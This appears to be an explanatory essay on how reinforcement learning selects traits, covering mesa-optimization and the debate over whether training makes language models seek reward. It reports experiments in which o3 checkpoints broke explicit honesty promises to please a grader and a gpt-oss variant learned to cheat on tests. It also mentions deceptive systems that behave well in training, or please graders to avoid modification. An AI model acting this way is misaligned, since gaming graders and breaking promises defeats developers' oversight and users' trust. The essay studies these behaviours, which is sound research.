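
*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced terms that much of the debate about learned goals still uses. A base optimizer, such as gradient descent, selects a system according to a criterion, the base objective. If that system itself searches for ways to achieve something, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. The main worry is that the two objectives differ. Hubinger and colleagues say the base objective in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

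This usage assumes that the return the programmer specified is also the criterion by which training selects. Omitting the outer discount can make the two differ. In the shared-parameter task at $\gamma = 0$, the updates climb $1-2p$ whichever return the programmer specified, and $1-2p$ is highest at the worst policy. The update causes this failure. The policy is a single probability and has not learned a goal of its own, though someone who looked only at the outcome might suspect that it had. In the two-state task, the programmer did specify a return, but the update is not the gradient of any function.

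In the comments on Turner's essay, Chris van Merwijk regards the use of the word "objective" as a matter of terminology. The 2019 paper's account of deception, in which a system behaves well in training for reasons of its own, was already based on the assumption that training reinforces existing computations. Turner replied that a reward function supplies a series of updates and need not be an objective at all. Nota and Thomas's theorem gives this wording some support, since the mismatched update can fail to be the gradient of any objective.

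The concept of a base objective can still survive in a weaker form. The reward function remains part of the program. Together with the discount and the data, it determines which behaviours the next update strengthens. Let $f(\theta)$ be the rate of some behaviour, such as how often a model apologizes. A small step along the average update $F$ changes it by

$$\Delta f \approx \alpha\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot F(\theta),$$

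whether or not $F$ is a gradient. Selection therefore has a definite direction at every setting of the parameters.

The formula becomes simpler when the policy makes a single choice $y$ and can set each probability freely. A natural gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the probability of $y$ by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Multiplying by a trait $f(y)$ and adding over all choices gives

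$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r).$$

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies this formula to language models and identifies it as the selection term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a tabular policy with many steps per episode, the natural gradient form of the mismatched update gives the same result in each state, with the advantage $A_\gamma$ in place of the reward.

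A trait can spread in this way without causing any reward. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and a phrase appears in 60 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The phrase's covariance with a right-or-wrong reward is $0.30 - 0.25 = 0.05$, so training makes it more common even if it has no effect on the grade. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with GRPO on a table-based policy. The experimenters gave each action a fixed trait and kept the reward function the same, varying only the trait's correlation with the rewarded quality. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

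*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* distinguishes this correlation from a feature's direct effect on the score, which it measures by deleting the feature from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged. The paper predicts that length will be the main case where the two differ. If a reward model gives higher scores for formatting, longer answers may score higher because they contain more formatting.

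When the updates are not the gradient of any objective, we can't predict where training ends by finding a function's maximum. Updates with a definite direction at every point can still go around in a loop, as GRPO's can when it compares answers in pairs. Anyone who argues that training leads to danger because the maximum of the base objective is dangerous therefore also needs to show that the updates climb that objective and get near its maximum.

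Some recent work on learned goals focuses on selection and doesn't assume a single objective. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes the behavioral selection model, which builds on Turner's essay. In this model, training selects among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that influence its actions, and can increase or reduce their influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* starts from the same model and argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. Both reasons also apply to some related goals.

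When the outer discount is missing, training does not always strengthen the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the shared-parameter task, $a_1$ earns more, but training strengthens $a_2$. A policy that pursued reward there would choose $a_1$, and training would make that choice less likely. Arguments that training selects for reward-seeking therefore rely on the improvement claim, as Christiano's does.

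### Evidence that training can produce reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a version of the motive claim directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims at what the developers want, so the experiment had to separate the two.

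Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behaviour measured how much they followed the grader. The researchers used training documents because a model might disbelieve such statements in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

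They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards finishing | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
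|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87 percent is close to its rate before it read any documents. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty had a large effect, nearly eliminating broken promises. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general.

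A later model might simply absorb documents better, which would widen any such difference. Coding tests by Højmark and colleagues provide a check on this explanation. They used three harmless style preferences, such as double quotes, and averaged over 14 evaluations. Some documents set the grader's preference against a user's or developer's, while others set two authorities against each other without involving the grader. The models sided more with the grader as training went on, but the documents' effect changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved. Better absorption alone should have increased both effects.

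A second experiment compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's thesis, because in some tasks the model's belief about the grader strongly affected what it did. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include models that please the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, so a model might seek the grader's approval in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

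Turner acknowledged in 2022 not having analysed systems that start from a pretrained language model. This may matter because a language model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about the grader may initially occur more often than one time in 10,000.

In a first attempt to find the effect elsewhere, vigji (2026), in the course project *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers. One negative result on a different model doesn't refute the findings on o3, but it is evidence against assuming that all such training increases reward-seeking.

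### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner had already suggested a cause in 2022. If training covers many different tasks, each task only occasionally strengthens the skills specific to it, whereas reasoning about reward can be useful in all of them. With 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a skill specific to one kind gets 100 updates, and a general strategy can get all 10,000. Parameter sharing lets many tasks strengthen the same habit here, whereas in Nota and Thomas's example it let one choice spoil another.

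*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy model, in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of training diversity against the initial frequency of reward-seeking reasoning.

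*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general account, a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The team, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is easier to test than a general claim that models will or won't come to seek reward, because a developer can vary the mix of tasks and measure the result.

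Højmark and colleagues' experiment compares the behaviour of saved models, so its results would mean the same whatever update rule had produced those models. This kind of account explains how a trait spreads by how each update changes the trait's frequency, which is well defined whether or not the update is a gradient.

But the explanation has to use the credit that the program assigns. In the shared-parameter task, a forecast based on total reward would get the direction wrong. This problem disappears with right-or-wrong rewards and $\gamma = 1$, but it can return in training like the kernel-writing model Kevin's. There, the low per-turn discount factor can discourage an ambitious first attempt even if it leads to a higher total score.
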